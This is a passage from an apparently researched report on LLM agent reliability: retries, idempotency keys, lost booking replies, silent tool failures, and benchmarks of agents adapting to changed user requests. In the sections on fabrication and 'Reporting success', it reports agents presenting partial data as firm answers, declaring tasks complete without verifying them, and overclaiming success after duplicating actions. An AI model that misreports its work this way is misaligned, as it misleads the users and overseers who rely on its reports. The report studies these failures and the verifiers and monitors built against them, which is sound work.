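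He and colleagues recommend reporting when the evidence arrived in each run and how many runs support each claim. They also advise distinguishing between preventing an error and correcting it later. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent eventually stopped endorsing the false confirmation, but that doesn't undo anything the customer did in the meantime.

Similar checks affect how the earlier results should be read. In the MCP study, 12.2% of the runs meant to contain faults had none, often because the agent answered without calling a tool. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded the runs without faults, the average loss rose from 60% to 67%. Gupta's recovery rates appear to count only visible errors such as timeouts and rate limits, so they are weak evidence of how well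 agents handle partial or out-of-date data.

### Rules for retrying and falling back

Much of this evidence supports handling routine errors in the scaffold, because ordinary code can read the error code and apply the same rule every time. A standard rule for temporary errors is exponential backoff, in which the scaffold waits one second before the first retry, then two, then four, and stops after a fixed number of attempts. Retrying immediately or at a constant interval adds load to a service that may already be overloaded. If the service gives a reset time, as Duffel does for rate limits, the scaffold should wait until then.

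A scaffold also has to stop retrying when an offer expires and search again. Airline systems can take up to 120 seconds to respond to an order, so Duffel requires software to wait at least 130 seconds. A scaffold that stopped waiting after 30 seconds would miss the reply to a booking that might have succeeded.

When retries run out, the agent needs a fallback, such as another flight, another provider or a human colleague. The scaffold can switch search providers without asking, but a different flight needs the traveller's approval unless the original instructions allow it. If no fallback works, the agent should say what failed and whether it has booked or charged anything.

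Agents need a stricter rule for retrying orders and payments than for retrying searches. Woo and colleagues warn that their advice to repeat a call could duplicate a payment, and would limit it to calls that only read data or that are protected against duplicates, for example by an idempotency key. Duffel states that no booking was made when it returns "service unavailable" or "order not created". Its general advice after a gateway timeout is also to retry later, but it gives no such assurance for that error. An agent that gets a gateway timeout while creating an order should check whether the order exists before retrying.

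## Lost replies and wrong results that look right

Suppose the airline issues the Lisbon ticket, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. After a little over two minutes, the scaffold stops waiting and reports a timeout to the agent, just as it would if the request had never reached the airline.

To compare the agent's options, assume that a travel agency makes 1,000 booking calls, that 2% of them lose their reply, and that half of those had gone through. These invented rates leave 20 uncertain calls:

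| Response to the timeout | Ten calls that went through | Ten calls that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | Ten duplicate bookings | Ten correct bookings |
| Give up and report a failure | Ten tickets the travellers don't know they have | Ten travellers without a ticket |
| Check for a booking, and retry only if there is none | Ten correct bookings | Ten correct bookings |

Giving up can still lead to a duplicate, because a traveller who hears that the booking failed may buy another ticket elsewhere. Checking first is clearly the best of the three options. Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests*, which covers flights, hotels and cars, warns developers not to treat a missing response as a failed booking, because the traveller may already have a confirmed and paid reservation.

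The strongest models usually check whether an action took effect before retrying it, even without special software. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, with instructions that each action should happen exactly once, and compared each run with a ledger of every action that took effect. When an action succeeded but its reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs and weaker ones in 18%. The same model can also behave inconsistently. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes a model that met the same ambiguous error twice and checked before retrying only once.

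### When the check comes back empty

A check can find no booking because the airline is still processing the request. When Li made the action take effect only after the timeout, the same strong models duplicated it in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and resent the request, and then the original went through too. In the invented example, if two of the ten calls that seemed to have failed were still in progress, an agent that checked first would still create two duplicates.

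Li proves that checking cannot remove this risk unless the delay has a known limit. After a timeout, the airline might never carry out the request, or it might do so after a delay. Until the delayed booking becomes visible, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that is certain to finish the job when the request is never carried out must resend it by some time T. If a delayed booking is still invisible at T, the agent has had the same information, so it resends then too and the traveller gets two tickets.

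If the airline guarantees to finish every request within a certain time, the agent can wait that long, allow for any lag in the booking records and then check whether the booking went through. Few services publish such a limit. Expedia completes 98% of bookings within 30 seconds, but some take several minutes, and its "not found" reply can mean that a booking failed or that it is still in progress. With some card payments, Duffel can confirm that a booking exists a couple of hours before the order appears in its system. An agent that searched Duffel's orders during that time, found nothing and assumed the booking had failed could buy a second ticket.

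### What an idempotency key adds

An idempotency key lets the agent resend safely without knowing what happened to the first request. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, describe how a server should treat one:

1. The customer's software generates a unique key and sends it with the request.
2. If the server hasn't seen the key before, it processes the request normally.
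3. If it has already completed a request with that key, it returns a reply consistent with the completed request and does not repeat the action.
4. If it is still working on the first request, it returns a conflict error, and the software waits.
5. If the key arrives with different details, such as another date, the server rejects the request.

Expedia combines a key with a check. The software gives each booking a unique reference. If no reply arrives within 90 seconds, it looks the booking up by that reference, and if it finds nothing, it resends the request with the same reference. If the first booking is still in progress, the resent request fails with an error because an itinerary with that reference already exists. The resent request therefore can't create a second booking, even if the lookup missed the first.

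In Li's simulation, letting agents attach a key to every action that changed a record cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents used keys in 98% of the runs where tools accepted them. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it retried.

Those mistakes are a good reason to let the scaffold manage keys. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and a second, irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models in the same family, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes. Ordinary code that stores one key per purchase isn't affected by labels, but it needs a definition of what counts as one purchase. A key for each tool call would let a retry through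 as a new purchase, while a key built only from the flight and date could block a traveller who wants a second seat.

Keys have other limits:

- Software can't assume that a server honours them unless the service documents it, as Jena and colleagues note.
- They expire. The payment company Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, and a later retry can start a new payment. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with any key.
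- They can be faulty. Sendle's *Making idempotency keys more resiliant* reports that the delivery company's customers could create duplicate orders despite using keys, if the retry arrived before Sendle had processed the original. Sendle has since fixed this.
- They protect only the request they belong to. Duffel refuses a second attempt to order the same offer, which works much like a key. An agent that reacts by running a new search gets new offers, and may get past that particular block.

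### Cancelling the duplicate

If a duplicate does get through, the agent can try a compensating action, which is meant to reverse the effect of an earlier one, such as cancelling the second ticket. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways a task can leave the outside world in the wrong state even if individual tool calls work correctly.

Three of the eight begin with an unknown outcome. If the agent resends the request, it may duplicate the action. If it assumes the request succeeded, a required action may be missing. If it tries to undo the action, it may refund a payment that never happened. The agent or the cancellation tool therefore also needs to check whether the action happened before undoing it.

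Cancellation may also recover only part of the loss. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and no tool returns an error, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable and the traveller can no longer take the trip as planned. Even a full refund can't reverse what other people did in the meantime, such as a colleague booking a seat on the same flight.

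Delaying the irreversible step is safer. The agent could get both prices, add them up and place a hold on the flight before paying for anything. That prevents the budget error, but the agent still can't make the flight and hotel purchases all-or-nothing unless both companies' systems support it. If the second payment fails, the agent has to keep an incomplete trip or cancel the first booking.

An agent also needs to know which tools support keys, status checks and cancellation. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The standard lets developers label a tool as safe to repeat, but it has no label to show that a tool accepts a key, can report whether an earlier request succeeded or can undo that request. About 26% of the tools had no safety labels. One publisher lowered that share by labelling all of its 44,227 tools. Among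 the rest, 47% had no safety labels.

### Why idempotency is not recovery

A key can prevent a second ticket without showing whether the first one exists. Stripe, for instance, stores the reply to a request with its key. If the original request ended in an internal server error, a retry with the same key returns the same error, even if the payment went through.

Xu (2026) tested this distinction in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu collected 96 responses from two language models, turned them into actions such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them through several versions of an agent's software. The tests injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost replies, repeated requests and failures to write records. A separate log at the receiving system recorded what actually happened. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

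The full version wrote each action in a ledger before sending it, attached a key to it and, after a crash, checked with the receiving system whether the action had taken effect, a step Xu calls reconciliation. In 200 comparisons involving crashes or repeated requests, the full version produced no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions produced 117. The other 83 comparisons included actions that the receiving system accepted only if the record was still in its earlier state, so a repeat failed automatically.

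The paper's title refers to the result of switching off reconciliation alone. The software still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a successful action, it could not tell whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could tell every time. Without it, a traveller would have a single valid ticket, but the agent would be unable to say whether the ticket existed.

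The 100 to 0 split is less surprising than it looks, because the outcome stays uncertain if the software never checks it. All the trials came from 24 constructed cases, and Xu built both the software and the receiving system. The experiment shows that preventing duplicates and finding out the outcome are separate tasks, but its percentages don't predict how often either would fail at an airline.

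The full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. Much of this slowdown may not matter for flights, because the median delay it added on Windows was 91 milliseconds and an airline can take two minutes to reply. A more serious drawback is that the software requires complete records, so when Xu made record-writing fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The usual alternative, though, is to declare such actions finished without evidence.

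### Wrong results without an error

A timeout at least signals to the agent that the outcome is uncertain. Only some kinds of silent failure are detected later. An out-of-date fare is caught when the agent tries to pay, because Duffel rejects an amount that doesn't match the order. But if a flight search returns only the first 50 of 120 flights, the agent may book the cheapest of the 50 and describe it as the cheapest available. The booking system won't report an error, because the ticket is valid.

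Some real tools return incomplete results. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, traced many failures to services that worked but returned only part of their data, for instance because they limited filtering or the number of results per page. The audit looked for illustrative cases, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

A false confirmation can be just as hard to detect. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a form to return an Amazon purchase, and the test software returned a fake success message. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order status.

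In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

### How agents turn bad data into false answers

Some agents present the faulty data as a firm answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured this in a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers gave four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) 30 tasks, each with a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool failed. They injected nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers with the correct ones.

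Agents gave the right answer in 45.6% of these runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama model. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, at 19.0%.

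The kind of fault made more difference than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one task, an agent received only half of a table, added it up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, because the agent invented no figures. The label covers such errors as well as invented values, so 17.3% is not the rate at which agents made things up. Both kinds of error are equally misleading to someone relying on the answer.

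The 38.3% figure for partial data may even be too low. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, often because the tool's reply was a single row that could not be shortened.

A further experiment, in which Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, supports the idea that plausible data causes the problem. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. They seldom repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data, presumably because they had not detected a problem.

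Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not help when the data was partial. An agent that doesn't detect missing data has no cue to apply the instruction.

### What a verification step can catch

Kaynar and colleagues next added a monitor, run by the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.6. After an error, it watched the agent's steps and could suggest a correction. Before the agent gave its final answer, ordinary code checked whether the main figures appeared in any tool result and recalculated simple totals. The monitor also checked whether the agent had answered the original question. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

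The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. But with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half a table passes the check because every row used came from the tool. In 224 of 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never intervened because it was triggered only by a visible error.

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) report a much better result. Their software diagnoses each fault, chooses a repair and verifies the result. In a simulation of 100 tasks with plausible but wrong tool results, systems without a verifier returned wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, compared with 0% with the verifier.

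Babu and Agrawal wrote the tasks, the faults and the verifier, so zero shows only that the verifier caught the errors they had planned for. In a smaller test with a live model, verification raised success from 29 of 30 runs to all 30. In the simulation, when faults produced visible errors, removing the verifier left the success rate unchanged at 99.3% and used about one fewer call per task.

A verifier needs independent evidence to compare a result with. For the truncated flight search, that could be the total number of matches or a marker that more pages exist. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines this kind of check in tests based on 15 real services. An invariant is a property that every correct reply must have. For example, if the traveller asked for 12 March, every flight in the results should leave on that date. In the tests,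 a language model acting as judge without such evidence left about 70% of answers wrong, even when it could block them.

The paper's own guard, SilentGuard, blocks an answer when the evidence doesn't support it. When 25% of tasks had faults, the agent with this guard answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Without a guard, the error rate was 24.6%. The guard withholds wrong answers but doesn't find the missing flights. It also blocked answers to a third of the tasks when only a quarter had faults, so at least eight in every 100 tasks went unanswered despite having no fault.

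### Reporting success

Agents often report success without verifying it, much as Replit's agent wrongly said a rollback was impossible. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. If an agent bought a traveller two tickets, the traveller would learn of the second one from a card statement.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may contribute. If the graders used in training reward reports that look complete and mark down those that mention gaps, models learn not to mention them. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but OpenAI has given a similar one for false claims by its o3 model.

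Agents may correctly answer that an action needs more evidence, yet still act without it. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) described proposed actions to agents and asked whether each should go ahead, be blocked or wait. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own scaffold, was right in 97.7% of cases, but it succeeded in 60.3% of separate tasks where it had to gather the evidence and then take a single action. Across the models, agents usually performed the action correctly once they had the necessary evidence. Most failures occurred because agents stopped investigating early or acted before the investigation was complete.

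A scaffold can make the confirmation step compulsory by refusing to send "Your flight is booked" until the agent has completed it.

### Which checks are worth their cost

Checking everything this way would be slow and produce many false alarms. The monitor in the fabrication study averaged 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps. An early version, which only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, blocked correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

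False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tool results are wrong and an agent flags results at the rates in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. It would flag about six of the wrong results and 265 of the correct ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. A traveller interrupted by every alarm would soon ignore them.

A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

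where p is the chance that something is wrong, d the chance that the check detects it and L the loss avoided. On the other side, c is the cost of the check, f its false-alarm rate and F the cost of a false alarm.

Take a booking that has timed out, with a 50% chance that a ticket already exists. If a duplicate costs £200 and a lookup finds the first ticket 90% of the time, the lookup saves £90 on average and costs almost nothing. For a routine search result, suppose the chance of an error is 1%, the loss is £20 and a false alarm costs £1 of the traveller's time. Relying on the agent's own suspicion would then save about 12p per result and cost about 27p in false alarms. A few lines of code that compare the dates and count the pages would cost about 1p if their false-alarm rate were 1%, and would be worthwhile if they caught a similar share of errors. (The sums of money are invented.)

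Payments, ticket purchases, cancellations and refunds therefore justify a lookup before and after, and sometimes a question to the traveller. Searches need only quick checks in code, at least until the agent is about to spend money based on a search result.

Some outcomes remain unknown even after the right checks. Expedia asks developers to keep trying to retrieve an unresolved booking for 30 minutes and then contact its support staff. During that time, the agent should tell the traveller that the booking may have gone through and that they could pay twice if they buy another ticket.

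## Users who change a request midway

An agent can handle every tool error correctly and still book the wrong trip, because the traveller may change the request after the agent has started. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, distinguish three kinds of change. If the first request was for the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on 12 March, they could look like this:

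- An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out: "I also need to land before noon."
- A revision corrects a detail that was wrong: "Sorry, make it the 13th."
- A retraction drops a condition: "It doesn't have to be direct."

After such a message, the agent has to update its goal, work out which earlier steps no longer fit, undo or redo those steps, and keep the rest. The amount of work depends on the change. Suppose the agent has already searched and put a flight on hold:

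| Message | Effect on earlier work | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Land before noon | None, if the held flight lands in time | Check the arrival time, and pick another flight from the same results if necessary |
| Make it the 13th | The search results and the hold are useless | Search again and hold a new seat |
| It doesn't have to be direct | The held flight still fits but may no longer be the cheapest | Search for flights with a stop, and switch only if one is cheaper |

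The traveller's name and card details remain valid in all three cases. After the revision, the agent should find a seat on the 13th before it gives up the one on the 12th, because the traveller may prefer the old date to no flight. If it has already paid, it also needs a compensating action for the first ticket.

An agent can update its goal and still overlook the steps that no longer fit. If a user changes a flight from the 12th to the 13th, the agent might reply "Of course, the 13th" and then pay for the flight it is holding on the 12th. The old hold is an example of stale state, which is information or settings from before the change that no longer match the request.

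### InterruptBench

Zou and colleagues built a test of this ability, InterruptBench, from 165 existing web tasks whose results a program can check. The tasks use working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map. For each kind of change, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote every request to make it incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. It then wrote a follow-up message that restored the original meaning, so the original answer still applied. The researchers checked by hand that each message was necessary.

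Each test had three stages:

1. The agent worked on the altered request without interruption, and the researchers counted its actions.
2. They replayed that run up to a set point, normally 60% of the way through.
3. They inserted the user's message, and the agent carried on from there.

They measured success against the final request, as a function of how many more actions the agent took:

SR(k) = the share of tasks that the agent completed within k actions of the message

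When users added to their request, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% within 30 actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. The percentages for all six models rose quickly and then flattened after roughly ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then seldom did so later.

For comparison, the researchers also graded the uninterrupted runs against the final request, although the agent had never received the message. Each task therefore has a pair of results. For additions, the 165 pairs break down as follows:

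| Model | Succeeded only with the message | Succeeded both ways | Succeeded only without the message | Failed both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 21 | 1 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | 18 | 4 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 11 | 3 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35 | 14 | 5 | 111 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 12 | 2 | 119 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27 | 9 | 5 | 124 |

With the message, Opus succeeded on 91 of 165 tasks (55%), including 21 on which it would have succeeded anyway, perhaps because it guessed the missing detail. The message rarely turned a success into a failure, but when it did, the agent could waste many actions. On the four tasks where this happened to Sonnet, it took an average of about 22 more actions than it had without the message.

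Opus did about equally well after all three kinds of change, with 55% for additions, 54% for revisions and 52% for retractions. Without the message, its success rates were 13%, 2% and 30%. (The appendix captions swap the labels of two outcome groups. These percentages follow the main text, which matches the paper's curves.)

The 30% is surprising, because every message was supposed to be necessary. In 50 of the retraction tasks, Opus reached the right answer while still working under a condition that the user would have dropped. Either the agent ignored the condition or the condition made no difference to the answer, just as a traveller who no longer insists on a direct flight may still end up on the same plane. Revisions are therefore the clearest test of whether an agent used the message, because the agent almost never succeeded on them without it.

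One of the map tasks illustrates stale state. The user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent had started planning a route from downtown when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the new origin but left the old one in the "From" field, so it reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated both routes before answering.

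A booking agent could make the same mistake if a search form still contains the old date. Before the agent pays, its scaffold could use ordinary code to compare the date, route and passengers in the order with the latest version of the request. This check would catch the error even if the model missed it, as long as the scaffold updated its record of the request after each message.

### What InterruptBench leaves open

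InterruptBench shows that agents used the new information, but it doesn't measure how much an interruption hurts their performance, because no run gives the agent the full request at the start. If Opus could complete 60% of the tasks with the full request, the interruption lowered its score by about five points. If it could complete 80%, the drop was about 25 points. The 73 tasks that it failed in both sets of runs may include many that it couldn't do under any conditions. Measuring the effect of a change would require a third set of runs that begin with the full request.

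The changes were also easy to accommodate. Zou and colleagues specify that interruptions "do not invalidate progress already made". The map example only loosely fits that rule, because the agent had to recalculate a route, but this took a few clicks and cost nothing. The benchmark therefore doesn't test what an agent does when a traveller changes the date after the airline has issued the ticket.

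In a further experiment, the message arrived 20%, 40% or 80% of the way through the task. Opus succeeded on 47% of tasks with the earliest message and 57% with the latest. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models make good use of earlier work, while smaller ones are hindered by it. The evidence for this is weak, because Sonnet did best with the earliest message and three of Haiku's four rows in the results table are exact copies of DeepSeek's, which suggests an error.

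Zou and colleagues also tested requests that needed three changes of mixed kinds. Opus succeeded on 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three. An agent that has received only one of the three messages is still working on a partly wrong request, so this rise doesn't mean that agents benefit from frequent interruptions. Opus achieved 52% to 55% when one message completed the request, which suggests that several changes are harder to absorb than one, although the requests weren't the same. DeepSeek fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

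### Moving on to another goal

Customers may also change the subject during a conversation, for instance from a reservation to a baggage question. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested such goal shifts with 315 tasks in banking, retail and airline service, using τ²-bench's software. The airline section has 100 tasks, half adapted from τ²-bench. Each task lists the customer's goals in order. The simulated customer might move to the next goal after four messages about the current one, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

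Shifts to a new goal are easier to handle than revisions, because the customer often announces them and the earlier work usually remains valid. Rana and colleagues count the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, calls a relevant tool and achieves the goal. If the customer changes the subject at turn 10 and the agent reaches these points at turns 12, 13 and 15, its recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

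The main measure, the recovery rate, uses only the first of these. A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. A shift would therefore count as recovered if the agent promised to look into the baggage question and then did nothing, but not if the agent correctly transferred a request it had no tool for.

On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal shifts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%. But Claude had the higher task score, a weighted average that gives partial credit (69.9% against 59.5%). Rana and colleagues report that pass^k often fell to zero on the new tasks, including GPT-4o's airline tasks. GPT-4o therefore acknowledged nearly every new goal but did not reliably complete whole tasks. The paper's abstract compares GPT-4o's recovery rate with 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the researchers say in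 the appendix that they lacked the credits to assess Gemini's recovery on these tasks, so that figure is best ignored.

*Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing changed and unchanged requests. In its test, ChronosBench, the agent can't immediately find a suitable car, home or ticket, so it sets a reminder and contacts the user when one appears. In the complex cases, the user changes the requirements after the reminder is set. The agent has to replace the reminder and stay silent until an offer meets the new requirements. If it keeps the old reminder, it will alert the user to offers they no longer want.

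Claude Sonnet 4 completed 98.2% of the 162 simple cases but only 72.2% of the 54 complex ones. The complex conversations are also longer, so users changing their minds may not explain the whole drop. A version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers had trained on similar conversations completed 85.2% of the complex cases. This suggests training can help, although it also gave the model an advantage by exposing it to the test's format.

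### Gaia2 and its simulated phone

Plans can also change because of other people. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combines changing events, unreliable tools and ambiguous requests in one test. The agent uses a simulated smartphone with 101 tools across 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxis. The phone has ten versions, each with a different fictional owner, contacts and messages.

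The phone runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform from Meta. Unlike in τ-bench, the clock keeps running while the model generates a response, and other people can send emails or cancel appointments in the meantime. The scaffold makes one tool call at a time and adds any new notifications to the model's context before each call to the model.

If a traveller writes "make it the 13th" while a booking agent with the same design is making the payment call, the model reads the message only after the call has ended. A scaffold can make this less likely by checking for new messages immediately before each committed action, but a message can still arrive while the airline is processing the payment.

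Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five categories. Two further categories, Noise and Agent2Agent, reuse 160 of these scenarios under harder conditions. The table shows pass@1 over three runs, with GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting:

| Category | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Gather facts from several apps | 79.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
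| Execution | Make a series of changes in the right order | 69.2% | 57.9% | 39.2% |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a task is impossible, contradictory or unclear | 51.9% | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Adaptability | Revise its work after a reply or a cancellation | 40.4% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Noise | Cope with tool failures and irrelevant events | 35.4% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% |
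| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Average | | 42.1% | 34.8% | 25.8% |

### How Gaia2 grades a run

Gaia2's grader checks every action that changes something on the phone against a reference list, instead of checking the end state. Details such as the ID of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. The order matters only where one action depends on another. The grader's verdicts matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs.

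This method is stricter than an end-state check because it fails an agent that enters an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects it, even though the calendar ends up right. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) object in *OmnilingualGAIA2* that this penalises harmless corrections. The objection is reasonable for calendars, but an agent that buys the wrong ticket, cancels it and buys the right one may have cost the traveller money, which an end-state check could miss.

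Gaia2 was built with more precautions against faulty answer keys than most benchmarks. According to *ARE* (2025), one annotator wrote each scenario and its solution, two others solved it independently, and a fourth compared the three solutions. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), another group adapted the benchmark to its own software, and the reference solutions passed all 800 scenarios. This confirms that the grader accepts the reference solutions, but some instructions could still have more than one reasonable reading.

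### Changed plans and noisy tools

In a typical Adaptability scenario, the user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend and to update the plan if the friend suggests another property or time. The agent makes the arrangements and reports back. The friend's reply then arrives, sometimes alongside misleading messages, and the agent must replace the calendar entry.

In this scenario, the reply makes finished work out of date, which is a case InterruptBench leaves out. The scenario is still easier than a traveller's sudden change of mind, because the user has explained in advance what the agent may do, the reply comes only after the agent has finished the first part, and a calendar entry is easy to replace.

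Even so, GPT-5 scored 29 points lower on Adaptability than on Execution, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 20 points lower. The two categories use different scenarios, so the gaps don't measure the effect of changed requests alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the open model Kimi K2 on Search and Execution but scored lower on Adaptability (17.5% against 24.0%). A buyer who expects customers to change their plans can't rely on a score from tasks that don't change.

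For the Noise category, the test software gives tools a 10% chance of failing, changes some of their descriptions and adds ten irrelevant events a minute, such as new emails. When Froger and colleagues varied the amount of noise, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 31.2% of scenarios with no noise, 35.0% with low noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% with high noise. The small rise with low noise is probably due to chance, but the steep fall with high noise is not. Because failures and distractions increased together, we can't tell from this experiment which did more damage.

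### Noticing a problem and acting in time

In one of Gaia2's Ambiguity scenarios, the user asks for an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. every day for six days and tells the agent to ask if there are conflicts. The agent passes if it does the clear parts of the request and reports the problem. The user doesn't reply, so Gaia2 doesn't test what the agent would do with an answer.

Annotators also had to include an instruction to report such problems in the scenarios, which gives the agent a hint. GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the problems at its high reasoning setting, and it passed only 20.6% of the scenarios at its minimal setting. Travellers seldom add such an instruction, so these scores may overstate how often an agent would notice an unclear booking request unprompted.

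More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score on Time scenarios, though, because the model could often choose the right action but took too long to do it. In one scenario, the agent messages the user's colleagues to ask who will order a taxi and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The grader accepts an action from five seconds early to 25 seconds late. GPT-5 passed 5.2% of Time scenarios with minimal reasoning and none with high reasoning. When the researchers counted every action as taking one second, however long the model thought, its high-reasoning score rose to 34.4%.

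Booking deadlines are usually longer than 25 seconds, so GPT-5 might still book some fares despite its zero on Time. But slow reasoning makes it more likely that a price will change or a new message will arrive before the agent acts. Froger and colleagues suggest responding quickly on routine steps and reasoning more deeply only when needed. In a booking, the agent could reason at length about an unclear request and then use a fast, fixed procedure to pay.

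### Newer scores

The models in the table date from 2025. In August 2026 Caciolai and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Gaia2 in English and in machine translations into ten other languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.2%, the lowest of those three.

That is much higher than GPT-5's average of 42.1%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The newer one is pass@3, which is more lenient than pass@1, and it covers only Search, Execution, Adaptability and Ambiguity. GPT-5 had already averaged 60.3% at pass@1 on those four categories. The newer models also used a different scaffold. The results therefore don't show how much agents have improved at handling changes.

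The order of difficulty is easier to compare, and it was the same across languages. Search was still the easiest of the four categories, followed by Execution, Adaptability and Ambiguity. Noticing changes and unclear requests was therefore still harder than carrying out clear instructions.

All seven models scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower on translated tasks. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translations and the rest to the grader. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, the loss of articles and plural endings contributed to the most serious cases of agents doing more than the user had asked. An airline whose customers speak several languages should therefore test changed requests in each language.

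### Passing a change on to other agents

A change is harder to handle when one agent delegates work to others. In Gaia2's Agent2Agent category, the main agent can't use the apps directly and has to message agents that can. In one experiment, teams using only Claude Sonnet 4 passed 29.3% of scenarios, and teams using only the weaker Llama 4 Maverick passed 8.5%. The two mixed teams passed 16.2% and 18.3%, so the choice of model for the main agent and for its helpers both affected the result.

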